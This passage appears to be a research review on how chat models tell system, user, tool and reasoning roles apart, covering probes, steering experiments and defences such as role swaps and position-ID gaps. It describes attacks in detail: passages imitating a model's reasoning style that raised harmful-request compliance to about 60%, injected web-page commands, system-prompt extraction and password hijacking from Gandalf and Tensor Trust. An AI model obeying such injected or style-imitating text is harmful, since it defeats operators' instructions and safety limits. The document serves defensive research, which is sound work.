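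**Invariance.** Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the goal of such training. Let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if some feature $Z$, such as style, had had the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance means that a change in this feature alone never changes the prediction. In symbols, the predictor $f$ must satisfy

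$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

whichever two values of the feature are compared. A model with this property for style would assign a message the same role in any style.

Ordinary datasets don't contain the same text in two versions, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for data that do exist. If the label influences the text, as a sender's role influences how a message reads, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. If the text influences the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the output must be independent of $Z$ overall, provided that $Z$ and the label are linked by a common cause rather than by how the data were selected. In one experiment on product reviews, penalising a classifier for violating the wrong condition made it more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

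For roles, this suggests a simple check on real logs. Among genuine user messages, the role a model assigns should not vary with style. A model that is invariant to style will pass, but passing does not prove invariance, because the check compares whole groups of messages and the model could still misjudge individual ones. Comparing each message with a version rewritten in another style tests invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues note that such pairs are hard to obtain for language, but this is less of an obstacle now that models can write them.

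The closest precedent for style-crossed data is a method for clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to diagnose from a caregiver's writing style. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) generates versions of the notes as other caregivers would have written them, with the diagnosis unchanged.

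They prove that when every style is equally common under every label, the best classifier for that data has the same error rate however style and label are linked in use, and no classifier has a lower worst-case error. This is a theoretical argument for crossing half of the messages in a two-role, two-style dataset. The proof assumes that each text contains all the relevant information in a form that style doesn't affect, an assumption that role tags satisfy unusually well. It also assumes perfect rewrites. For imperfect ones, their bound on the error grows with the average distance between the rewritten texts and genuine texts in the target style.

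On notes from a different hospital, the method raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 over a classifier trained on the original notes. It did not help on notes from the same hospital. In a set of restaurant reviews with an artificial shortcut, the method raised accuracy from 64% to 75%, whereas adding examples that a language model generated without attention to the shortcut lowered it to 62%.

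Feder and colleagues also describe how a rewriter can mistake content for style. If a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure, a rewriter that imitates this caregiver's notes may invent blood pressure readings. Likewise, a rewriter that learns a "user style" from ordinary user messages could add a request to a tool's output, because users usually make requests. The clinical study's remedy was to imitate notes about patients with similar medications and test results. Similarly, a developer rewriting tool output that only reports facts could imitate user messages that also only report facts.

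### When counterfactual data fail

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) later found that training on edited sentence pairs helped no more than training on a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust on difficult examples.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose a worker turns a true statement about children eating into a false one by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on such edits can learn to look only at verbs and miss a change from two children to three. The paper shows that, in a simple linear model, editing every feature that determines the label produces the ideal classifier. If the edits change only some of those features, the others stay the same while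 the label flips, so they look unrelated to the label. The resulting classifier can be worse than one trained without edited data. In a special case with equal noise in every feature, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

The same pattern appears in real data. A RoBERTa model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new examples of that type but 55.0% on edits involving negation. Training on the same amount of ordinary data gave 69.3% on the negation edits. With the number of examples fixed at 1,400, more varied edits improved accuracy on a different dataset. Negation words already predicted contradictions, and the editing strengthened this shortcut. On a test where negation was misleading, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

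Language models have since taken over much of the editing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a pipeline that finds the two-word phrases most closely tied to one answer, then uses a model to rewrite the accompanying sentence so that each phrase also appears with a conflicting answer. This makes editing less work but does not make it reliable. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested machine-written counterfactuals in six languages and found that flaws in the examples limited the gains in accuracy and robustness.

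*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found that removing one shortcut in image recognition can also strengthen another. The equivalent for roles would be a model that relies less on style and more on text that imitates role boundaries.

### How far the analogy with roles holds

Some of these lessons carry over directly. In both fields, pairing one text with different right answers helps, but editing leaves traces that a model can detect. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell rewritten film reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

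A message's role is easier to change than a review's opinion, because the role depends on one tag, which software can change exactly without touching the text. A review expresses its opinion through many words, and editors will overlook some of them. The failure that Joshi and He describe should therefore be rarer when the model only has to identify the sender. It can still occur when the model has to decide whether to obey a command in a file, because the user may have delegated authority to the file. If the training pairs vary the tag but never vary whether the user delegated authority, a model may learn to ignore the delegation.

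Roles are harder in other respects. The guarantees by Veitch, Feder and their colleagues cover changes in how often a style accompanies a label, but not an attacker who designs a web page to deceive a model and can use cues that never occurred in training. An imitated role boundary is one such cue, and it is especially difficult because it resembles the evidence the model is supposed to use.

A classifier is given the correct label for every example, while a chat model learns about roles only through the replies it should give. Those replies may reasonably depend on style, since a user who writes casually may prefer a casual answer. The role that a model assigns to a text should not change with the text's style, but a developer who penalised every difference between replies to differently styled versions of a message would also remove differences that users want.

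Finally, the older results give little indication of how much a large chat model would gain. In Joshi and He's tests, edited data made almost no difference to BERT and lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He suggest that the extra pretraining had already taught RoBERTa much of what the edits could teach. That explanation may not extend to roles, because web text contains plenty of evidence about word meanings but almost none about the special tokens that mark a genuine sender.

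## Measurements of how released models identify roles

In ordinary training data, writing style and role tags identify the role equally well, so researchers have to measure the trained model to find out which one it learned to use. Some read the role from the model's internal activations. Others present the same text under different roles and check whether the model's response changes.

### Role probes trained on web text

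To train their role probes on identical web text under each role tag, Ye and colleagues used 250 passages per model, every one 1,024 tokens long. They recorded the activations at every token except those of the tag itself. For each layer they then fitted a linear classifier that converts a token's activation vector $h$ into a probability for each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'}}}$$

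where $w_r$ and $b_r$ are weights that the classifier learns for role $r$. The probability of the user role is the token's user score, and the other roles have scores of the same kind. A high user score means that the activation resembles those that a user tag produces in neutral text.

Identical passages rule out subject and style as cues, but not position. Many chat templates place the reasoning before the answer in the assistant's turn, so answers come later in the text. Ye and colleagues added random filler to the reasoning block and a matching amount before the other roles' tags, so that position didn't reveal the role. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on web passages outside its training set and recognised the roles in real conversations with correct tags.

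These probes work only because role tags affect how a model processes neutral text. Without that effect, a passage would produce the same activations under every tag, and the classifier would perform at chance. The size of the tags' effect relative to that of style remains to be measured.

### Conversations with missing and wrong tags

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They scored the same words with the correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation under a single user tag.

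| Original role of the text | Score shown | Correct tags | No tags | All under a user tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning score | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | User score | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | Assistant score | 96% | 92% | 92% |

In the last column, the reasoning text had a user score of 2% and the assistant text had 1%. Every score in that column would be high if the tag determined the role. Ye and colleagues conclude that the tag and the style activate the same internal feature, and style activates it more strongly.

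Style may not be the only cue. Without tags, the conversation still runs from question to analysis to answer, so the model could also infer the speaker from that order.

A larger test used 200 conversations and four models. Ye and colleagues kept the human users' messages and had each model write its own replies, so the assistant text was in the model's own style. They then put the entire conversation under a tool tag.

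| Model | User text, user tag: user score | User text, tool tag: user score | Assistant text, assistant tag: assistant score | Assistant text, tool tag: assistant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

User text under a tool tag still had a user score of 76 to 88% and a tool score of at most 20%. But the wrong tag lowered the user score in every model, by 3 to 12 percentage points.

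A rough calculation puts the tag and the text on one scale. Suppose that the words contribute an amount $S$ to the log-odds of "user" against "tool", and that the tag adds $T$ if it is a user tag and subtracts $T$ if it is a tool tag. For Nemotron-3-Nano, the user score was 88.1% and the tool score 5.3% under the user tag, and 78.7% and 18.2% under the tool tag. Then

$$S + T = \ln\frac{88.1}{5.3} \approx 2.81, \qquad S - T = \ln\frac{78.7}{18.2} \approx 1.46$$

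which gives $S \approx 2.14$ and $T \approx 0.67$. The words count about three times as much as the tag. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 2.6 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 5.2 for gpt-oss-120b. (It treats average scores as if they belonged to a single token, and $S$ includes subject and turn order as well as style.)

In their longer account, Ye and colleagues write that every model they tested separated user text from assistant text well along linear directions, but that fewer separated reasoning text well, and that gpt-oss-20b was unusually good at separating all the roles. The internal measurements of imitated reasoning therefore come mostly from gpt-oss-20b.

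For the system role, position had more influence than the tag. Ye and colleagues stripped the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message at the hundredth token. Untagged text at the start had a system score close to 100%, and the score fell steadily from there. The tagged system message scored about 5%. They ran this test only on gpt-oss-20b, but the result is a concern for style-crossed data, which leave each message in its usual place and so would not weaken a rule based on position.

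### Taking the style out of imitated reasoning

To test whether style also affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues used a benchmark of 313 harmful requests that the tested models almost always refuse. They combined each request with a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning and justified an answer. The passage was under the user tag, so a model that followed the tag would have treated it as the user's claim. Six OpenAI models complied with about 60% of the requests on average.

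The researchers then had a language model reword each passage in ordinary prose while keeping the argument. Compliance fell from 61% to 10%, and it fell in all six models. Absurd justifications in the right style got 60% compliance, about the same as the 63% for plausible ones.

The probe scores changed along with the behaviour. In gpt-oss-20b, the imitated passages had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. After rewording, their reasoning score fell to 29% and their user score was 63%. When Ye and colleagues grouped all 626 attempts by reasoning score, 9% succeeded in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

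The rewording removed unusual syntax, repetition and characteristic vocabulary together, so the result does not show which of these the models relied on. Replacing only one two-word phrase typical of reasoning lowered the success rate by 19%.

The six models date from 2025. According to Ye and colleagues, the leading closed models now mostly resist this attack, apparently because they have learned to discount passages that don't sound like their own reasoning. If so, these models still identify roles by style and have only become harder to imitate.

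A second experiment tested the more common attack, in which a web page contains a command for an agent. Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and put it in 212 different surrounding texts, some of which made a claim about who had sent it. In 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b, commands with the lowest user scores succeeded 2% of the time, and those with the highest succeeded 70% of the time.

The user score predicted success even in a logistic regression that controlled for the command's claimed sender. The score's coefficient was 6.01, so a ten-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of success by $e^{0.601} \approx 1.8$. Such a rise would increase a command's chance of success from 10% to 17%, for example.

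### Whether the measured role causes the behaviour

A probe shows that a linear classifier can read information from the activations, but not that later layers use it. A probe can also miss information that is there.

To illustrate the second problem, suppose a model stores a message's role in two numbers, and in neutral text both are +1 under a user tag and −1 under a tool tag. Both numbers predict the role equally well in neutral text, so a classifier trained on it would add them. Now suppose user-like style adds 3 to the first number only. A tool message in that style then gives +2 and −1, a total of +1, and the classifier labels it as user text. The second number still records the tool tag correctly, and the model might be using that number.

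Style could raise the probe score and the success rate separately, so a correlation between them doesn't establish that one causes the other. Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their flaws), raised this objection on the forum LessWrong after repeating the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card. The effects had the same direction as in the original. Mogford then tried to change the model's internal representation of role without changing the text.

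The first attempt used steering, adding a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. Mogford steered along the probe's reasoning direction on 16 harmful questions. With the reasoning score raised to about 0.93 in both cases, passages in the reasoning style succeeded 75% of the time and reworded ones 25%. This difference at the same score suggested that the probe measured something that accompanied the behaviour without causing it.

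A control experiment then undermined this conclusion. Mogford built a direction from the difference between attempts that succeeded and attempts that the model refused. Steering towards success should have increased compliance, but the rate for reworded passages fell from 25% to 19%. Steering towards refusal lowered the rate for styled passages only from 75% to 62%. Because the method barely changed behaviour even along a direction built for that purpose, its failure along the role direction was not evidence for the conclusion, and Mogford withdrew it.

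The second attempt was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Mogford replaced the activations of the styled passages with those of their reworded versions, and the success rate fell from 75% to 25%. A random change of the same size lowered the rate just as much, so the drop could not be attributed to role.

Two of Mogford's observations are evidence against role having a causal part. About 95% of the difference between styled and reworded activations lay outside the probe's role directions, and the probe no longer predicted success among passages of a single style. The first is weak evidence because rewording changes vocabulary and syntax throughout a passage, so most of the difference would lie outside those directions even if the role component caused the entire effect. The second is harder to dismiss, though it comes from 16 questions and one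 model.

In a reply to Mogford's post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the probe directions measure the model's sense of role but don't cause it, and said that the team's early steering results were not robust. The author defended the causal claim with a method from economics. Researchers who can't control a suspected cause look for an instrument, which is something that shifts the cause and affects the outcome only through it. In the agent experiment, the instrument is the wording around the fixed command. Any hidden factor behind both the user score and the success rate would have to respond to genuine tags and to claims about the sender, and also influence compliance. The author argued that such a factor is role perception or a part of it, but conceded that the rewording experiment is less clean because rewording changes many things at once.

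The argument holds only if the wording affects compliance solely through perceived role. Words that set a command apart from the rest of a page might also raise compliance directly, by making the command more noticeable or making it read more like a complete instruction. Controlling for the claimed sender does not rule this out.

A later steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b provides more direct evidence for the agent attack. The experimenters recorded the model's activations on one command, preceded by wording that attributed it to either the user or a tool, and used the average difference as a steering vector. Adding the vector to commands attributed to a tool raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 80% as the strength increased, more than random vectors did. Subtracting it from commands attributed to the user lowered the rate to almost 0%. There were 50 runs at each strength, and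 20 for each random control.

In this experiment the text stayed the same, and steering changed the behaviour more than random vectors did, which neither of Mogford's methods had shown. But the steering vector came from claims about the sender, so it may also carry other effects of that wording, such as prominence, which random vectors don't control for. The experiment makes it likely that a user-like representation leads this model to obey, but it remains open whether a reasoning-like representation does the same.

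Steering results can differ this much because the direction that best predicts an outcome is often poor at changing it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between system and user instructions in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear classifier using the activations just before the reply predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict, the styles and the order.

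On four of these conflicts, the model followed the system instruction 13.2% of the time without steering. Steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised this only to 15.6%, while steering along the average of four directions, each fitted to one type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. So when steering along a probe's direction fails, that is weak evidence that the measured property has no effect.

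### Probes trained on conversations of random tokens

Edelman and colleagues wanted probes that could detect attacks on a running model. The software that assembles a conversation has access to every message's true role, so it can raise an alarm whenever a probe classifies part of a tool message as something other than tool output.

The probes were trained on artificial conversations in the model's own chat format, with random tokens as the content of each turn. Turns varied in order and length, with a median length of 40 tokens. Each probe read the activations of all layers together and had to distinguish tool text from user and assistant text. In use, a tool message received the score of its highest-scoring token, so an attacker couldn't lower the score by adding harmless text.

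The probes detected more than 99% of attacks on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with no false alarms on 2,156 clean runs and conversations. The test included only attacks that had misled the model at least once in eight runs. Asking the model directly who had sent a passage worked just as well until the attack text also included instructions for answering such questions. Detection by this method then fell to 25% for Qwen and 0% for Gemma, while the probes still caught every case.

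Edelman and colleagues also trained more than 100 probes per model on single web passages, following the design of Ye and colleagues, and compared the best of them with the probes trained on random conversations. The web-passage probes detected fewer attacks. The candidates covered different layers, combinations of layers and groupings of roles, so those choices probably don't explain the gap. The amount of data was also similar, with roughly 1.4 million labelled tokens for the random conversations and at most about 1.2 million for the web passages, although the web passages came from only 250 documents.

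Using whole conversations is a more likely explanation, and Edelman and colleagues credit it with the improvement. A single wrapped passage contains little for the probe to detect besides one role's tags. A conversation contains many tags, and the probe has to learn which one applies to the current token. The same distinction matters in an attack, where text in a tool message resembles a user's turn. Random tokens probably help too, because they resemble no role.

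The lack of false alarms suggests that ordinary variation in the style of tool output seldom causes a serious misreading, which qualifies the earlier evidence that style overrides tags. The clean tests included agents that read emails and documents, which often contain requests and informal language. If user-like wording alone were enough to make a model treat tool text as user text, some of these messages should have triggered the alarm. However, emails to colleagues may differ too much from requests to an assistant to be a hard test. Some of the attacks also imitated message boundaries, so they don't isolate the effect of style.

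### The same text under another role

Behavioural tests can isolate the tag by giving two roles equivalent text. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, wrote conversations in which the user and the assistant assign conflicting values to the same symbols, or conflicting colours to the same objects. At the end, the model has to state one value or colour. The statements have the same form in both roles, and each role has the last word equally often. The measure of bias is

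$$\frac{N_{\text{user}} - N_{\text{assistant}}}{N_{\text{user}} + N_{\text{assistant}}}$$

where the two counts are the answers that agree with the user and with the assistant. A model that ignored roles would score about 0.

Of 52 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored highest, at close to +0.8, which means about 90% of their answers agreed with the user. Most models trained to follow instructions favoured the user. Models without such training and models trained to reason scored near zero.

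A model might score near zero even if it can detect the tag. Pan and colleagues read 100 answers from each of two reasoning models and found that these models mostly searched for the latest value, regardless of who had stated it. That policy is sensible in a task where neither speaker has more authority, and a model could follow it even if it can identify who said what.

Conflicts between system and user instructions do involve authority. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose. They measured how often a model followed an instruction in the system message when the user message contradicted it, and compared that with how often it followed the same instruction when both appeared in one user message. Using the system message raised compliance by 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and by about 20 for gpt-oss-20b and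 Gemma-4-E4B. It made almost no difference for two models, including Gemma-3-27B, whose chat template has no separate system role. It lowered compliance in three others, by 15 points in Qwen2.5-7B and by 26 and 29 in two Llama models.

Style also affected compliance in these tests. Phrasing the system instruction with more authority raised compliance by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b but had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B. User messages written like attempts to bypass the rules reduced compliance with the system instruction almost to zero in both Llama models, but not in the models that gave weight to the system role.

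Moving an instruction into a system message also separates it from the competing instruction, which may partly explain the negative results. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, measured this effect with WhoWins, a benchmark of 1,080 scenarios that varies how each instruction reaches the model. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them with reasoning switched on and off, for a total of 26 configurations. The models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72 to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23 to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. The message boundary could therefore account for part of the low compliance that Balp-Straffon and colleagues found in some models, and the gains in the other models may be understated.

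WhoWins also tests the system role directly. Laddha and colleagues put an operator's instruction in either the real system message or a user message, with the same line above it naming the operator as the source. The instruction hierarchy gives system messages priority over user messages. But in tasks that required a tool call or a file, an instruction placed at the start won less often in the system message than in a user message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points.

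A complication is that the chat templates put tool definitions in the system message, so an instruction there sits beside them, while the user version comes after them. In formatting tasks, which offer no tools, none of the 26 configurations showed the drop. The two gpt-oss models did 11 to 26 points better with the real role in the other types of task, which concerned formatting, the order of steps and whether to refuse an action. When the operator's instruction came last, they followed it about 88% of the time in the real role and 54 to 63% of the time as labelled user text. OpenAI trained these models to rank system and developer messages above user messages, which probably explains the gain, although their chat format also differs from that of the Qwen models in the study.

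Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, kept the text of injected instructions fixed and varied whether the markers around them were real special tokens. Obedience changed by 39 to 66 points in three of four model families and by 8 points in Qwen3-8B.

### Ignored tags or one cue among several

The evidence fits better with Ye and colleagues' longer account, which calls the tag "just one signal among many", than with their occasional statement that models ignore the tag when it conflicts with style. Changing only the role changes many models' answers, and even in the four-model probe test, the wrong tag moved every score toward the role it named.

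Released models behave as if the tag weight $w$ in the two-layer network described earlier were above zero but too small to override a strongly conflicting style. The weight also seems to differ between models and roles. In a separate test, Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent a passage and likewise found that some relied more on content and others more on imitated boundaries.

The behavioural results can't be converted directly into such a weight, because they also depend on how much authority a model gives each sender. Llama-3.1-8B may identify a system message correctly and still follow the user instead. In that case, style-crossed data would help only if its responses taught the right order of authority.

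Nearly all of these measurements describe models as their developers released them, after training on data in which style and role usually went together, so they can't show what the same models would have learned from different data. Pan and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they also fine-tuned several models of up to 8 billion parameters to prefer either the user's or the assistant's statements. A few hundred training steps were enough to shift the preference in either direction, and the change carried over from symbols to colours and realistic debates. The training had little effect on three tests of general ability.

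A model can therefore learn a new use of the tag from artificial examples and apply it to natural text. But the training statements had the same style in both roles, so the model never had to follow the tag over a misleading style, as it must with style-crossed data.

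## Experiments that swap content between system and user messages

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (ICML 2025) provides the most direct evidence on role swaps. The researchers suspected that earlier defences against prompt injection had taught models to recognise attack phrases rather than roles. Standard tests couldn't settle this because developers had put attacks only in user messages, in both training and testing.

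### A model that refuses whoever is asking

To test their suspicion, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on data modelled on OpenAI's 2024 instruction hierarchy work. They tested it in ten domains, such as finance and law. Each system message set a limit and specified a fixed refusal to use. For example, a financial assistant could give general tips but had to decline requests for specific investment advice. The user then asked for what the limit ruled out.

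The researchers added a sentence telling the model to disregard the limit, either at the end of the system message or at the start of the user message. These positions are adjacent in the token stream, so almost the only difference is which message contains the sentence. The correct response depends on the placement because only the operator, who set the limit, can lift it.

| Model | Refusals with the override in the user message | Refusals with the override in the system message |
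|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before this training | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after this training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The training shrank the difference between roles from 26 percentage points to 0.6. It could not have improved the model's handling of user overrides in this test, since the original model already refused all of them. A cautious model might refuse a system message that sets a limit and then lifts it just because the message is strange, but the original model complied with such messages about a quarter of the time.

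### Harmless training data and hostile tests

For their main experiments, the researchers trained models on the roughly 2,300 harmless, ambiguous examples described earlier and tested them on attacks. The system instructions included requests to summarise, translate or check grammar. To produce the target responses, the researchers told Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to treat the user text as material for the task. They then fine-tuned the same model on these responses. They repeated the work with Google's Gemma-2-9B, which has no system role, so they added one to its chat template.

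This set-up treats all user text as data, which is stricter than the instruction hierarchy and gives the user about the same standing as a tool. The researchers chose it because it makes failures easier to interpret. If users could give some instructions, a model that obeyed the wrong one might have confused the roles or missed the conflict between instructions.

In the tests, the system message made the model a password checker. The attacks came from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to trick a model into revealing a secret or granting access. Three of the four test sets contained attempts to extract the system message, and the fourth contained attempts to gain access without the password. One of the Gandalf sets had 114 attacks, and the researchers drew 500 from each of the other three sets.

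Fine-tuning changed only the query and key weights, the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. Training only these weights suits a task that depends on finding the right tag, but training all the weights might give different results.

### Task type as a substitute for role

After training on the original data, the Llama model resisted most Gandalf attacks but only a third of those from Tensor Trust. In one of the simpler attacks that still worked, the system message told the model to grant access only if the user's text contained a secret phrase. The user asked for a grammar check instead. The model carried out the check, and its answer amounted to granting access.

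Grammar checks resembled tasks in the training data, where such tasks always came from the system. The model seemed to have learned to treat such requests as instructions wherever they appeared. To test this, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. A model that used the tags would have switched to the other task, but the responses stayed largely the same.

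They then added role swaps to the training data. In the example about whether humans could live forever, the question would move to the system message and the instruction to classify it to the user message. The right response would now be to answer the question without classifying it. The table shows the share of attacks that the Llama model resisted.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | Original data | With role swaps added |
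|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The gain on Gandalf Summarization is only about five attacks out of 114, which could be chance. On Tensor Trust, failures fell from 67% to 4% on extraction and from 67% to 28% on hijacking, and these gains are far too large to be chance.

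Longer training doesn't explain the improvement either. The researchers used two examples per step and stopped when the validation loss levelled off. With role swaps, the Llama model stopped after 500 steps, or about 1,000 examples, but it used the full set of about 2,300 when trained on the original data. It learned more from the swapped data even though it saw fewer examples and none of them contained an attack. This is good evidence that breaking the link between content and role changes which cue a model relies on.

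### Closeness to the start of the text

The swaps left the system message first in every example. A model could still identify instructions by their position, so the researchers tested whether it did.

In the researchers' data, the system message contained only the task. Real system messages often begin with general remarks about what the assistant is and how it should behave. When the researchers inserted such remarks before the task, the fine-tuned model became much easier to attack. Inserting them after the task did less harm. In both cases the task was still in the system message, under the correct tag.

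The meaning of the remarks might have caused the damage, so the researchers built a narrower test to isolate the effect of distance. The system message asked the model to answer yes or no to whether the user's text contained a certain password. The user's message tried to make the model begin its reply with a different word. The researchers could then compare the scores the model gave to "Yes", "No" and the attacker's word as its next token. With no inserted text, the model got every case right. The first few inserted sentences lowered its accuracy below 50%, and further sentences lowered it gradually.

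Next they replaced the inserted text with meaningless tokens such as line breaks. Finally they inserted nothing and changed only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text. Higher numbers made the task appear further from the start. In both cases, the model gradually stopped treating the task as an instruction as the distance grew.

Each test could disrupt the model for reasons other than distance, since a run of blank tokens is odd input and a jump in the numbering is unfamiliar to the model. But the two tests alter different things and produced the same pattern, so distance is the likelier cause.

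The researchers concluded that the model gave special authority to the first tokens and treated everything after them as equal, so a real task that came after a bland opening remark had no priority over the user's request. They suspect that pretraining makes this rule easy to learn, because language models tend to attend heavily to the first tokens of any text, a pattern known as the attention sink, and encounter special tokens far less often. The experiments did not test this explanation.

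More varied data helped again. Adding training examples with general remarks before the task made the model rely less on closeness to the start.

### Position effects in other models

Position also affects models that never had this training. In gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues' probe rated untagged text at the beginning as more like a system message than tagged text further on, which they regard as confirming the position hypothesis. They also tested whether perceived role predicts behaviour, using 160 prompts in which the system and user instructions conflict. The probe's system score relative to its user score predicted which instruction the model followed with an AUC of 0.74. This means that if you pair each prompt where the model followed the system with each one where it followed the user, the score ranked 74% of the pairs correctly. Prompt length had an AUC of 0.59, and guessing would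 give 0.5.

The direction of the effect varies, however. When Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting operator instructions in one system message, the first won 64 to 89% of the time in every configuration, much as the inserted-remarks experiment would suggest. But when the conflicting instructions were in separate messages, the Qwen 3 models favoured the later one, which won 69 to 89% of conflicts among user, tool and memory text. Moving the operator's instruction from first place to last raised its success rate in these models by 20 to 48 percentage points, whereas a model that gave authority to the opening text would have followed it less often.

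*IHDec* (2026) describes a control experiment on how strongly each role influences the first token of the reply. The user message had more influence than the system message, possibly because it came last. But the pattern persisted when the system message moved to the end, so *IHDec* attributes it to role. The control was designed to rule out a preference for recent text and is weaker evidence against a preference for the beginning. However, a model that simply favored whatever came first should have given the system message more influence in the usual order.

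Closeness to the start is therefore probably something that particular models learned from particular data, and other training can produce a different preference.

### A gap in the position numbers

The researchers wanted a remedy that would not depend on finding each shortcut. Their method, position-enhanced fine-tuning, leaves the text alone and adds a gap in the position IDs between the system message and the user message. If the last system token has number $k$, the first user token gets

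$$k + 1 + d$$

where $d$ is the size of the gap. With $d = 512$, a system message that ends at position 8 is followed by a user message that starts at position 521. Within each message, the numbers still rise by one. The software sets the gap, so a user can't type an imitation of it, and it changes the position of every user token, while a tag appears only at the start of a message.

The researchers tried gaps from 64 to 1,024 and used validation loss to choose 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. They compared the method with plain fine-tuning and with a version that also trained the embeddings of the special tokens around the role word. All models in this table learned from the original data, without role swaps.

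| Model and test set | Plain fine-tuning | Special tokens also trained | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% |
| Llama, Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama, Tensor Trust extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama, Tensor Trust hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma, Gandalf Summarization | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma, Gandalf Ignore | 100% | 100% | 100% |
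| Gemma, Tensor Trust extraction | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma, Tensor Trust hijacking | 37% | 37% | 50% |

Training the special tokens made little difference. The position gap helped a lot against extraction, but it added only 4 points against hijacking in Llama and lowered the score on Gandalf Summarization by 5 points. That drop is about six attacks, so it may be due to chance. Gemma already resisted nearly all the Gandalf attacks, so it had little room for improvement there.

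In this study, role swaps worked better than the gap against the task-type shortcut. Llama scored 94%, 94%, 96% and 72% on the four sets after plain training with swaps, compared with 85%, 94%, 62% and 37% with the gap on the original data.

The gap was more useful against the position shortcut. When the researchers trained on data with role swaps and inserted general remarks before the task, the models with a gap of either size resisted more attacks than all the alternatives, including a model trained on examples with such remarks. These models combined both remedies, the role swaps and the gap.

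The gap did little harm on ordinary inputs. Llama judged 98% of normal password attempts correctly after plain training, 97% with a gap of 256 and 96% with a gap of 512. Gemma scored 100% in every version. On 500 general instructions, the replies were about as likely under the original model as those from plain training. These checks cover only a small part of what people use chat models for.

Long system messages may be a weakness. The training prompts were short, so only user text had high position numbers. A model could learn to treat any token with a high position number as data, including the later tokens of a system message several thousand tokens long. The gap would then have taught the model a new form of the position shortcut.

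### Role swaps in newer models

The closest later study uses newer models and many more swaps. Every pair of instructions appears in both arrangements in the dataset by Chen and colleagues described earlier, where each instruction asks for the other message to be processed. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B on it with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a right response relative to a wrong one.

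The success measure was performance under conflict divided by performance on the same task without a conflict. Averaged over four benchmarks, this ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. It rose in all ten test categories, including conflicts with tool output and conflicts in languages other than English, although the training pairs were in English and had only system and user messages. Average performance without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma.

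These results show that artificial swaps can improve behaviour on realistic tasks, but Chen and colleagues trained no model on unswapped pairs alone, so it is unclear how much the swapping contributed. Message order could also explain the improvement. The system message comes first in all the training pairs, and higher-ranking text usually comes first in real conversations too, with system before user and user before tool. A model that learned to follow the earlier message when two conflict would improve on many of the same tests.

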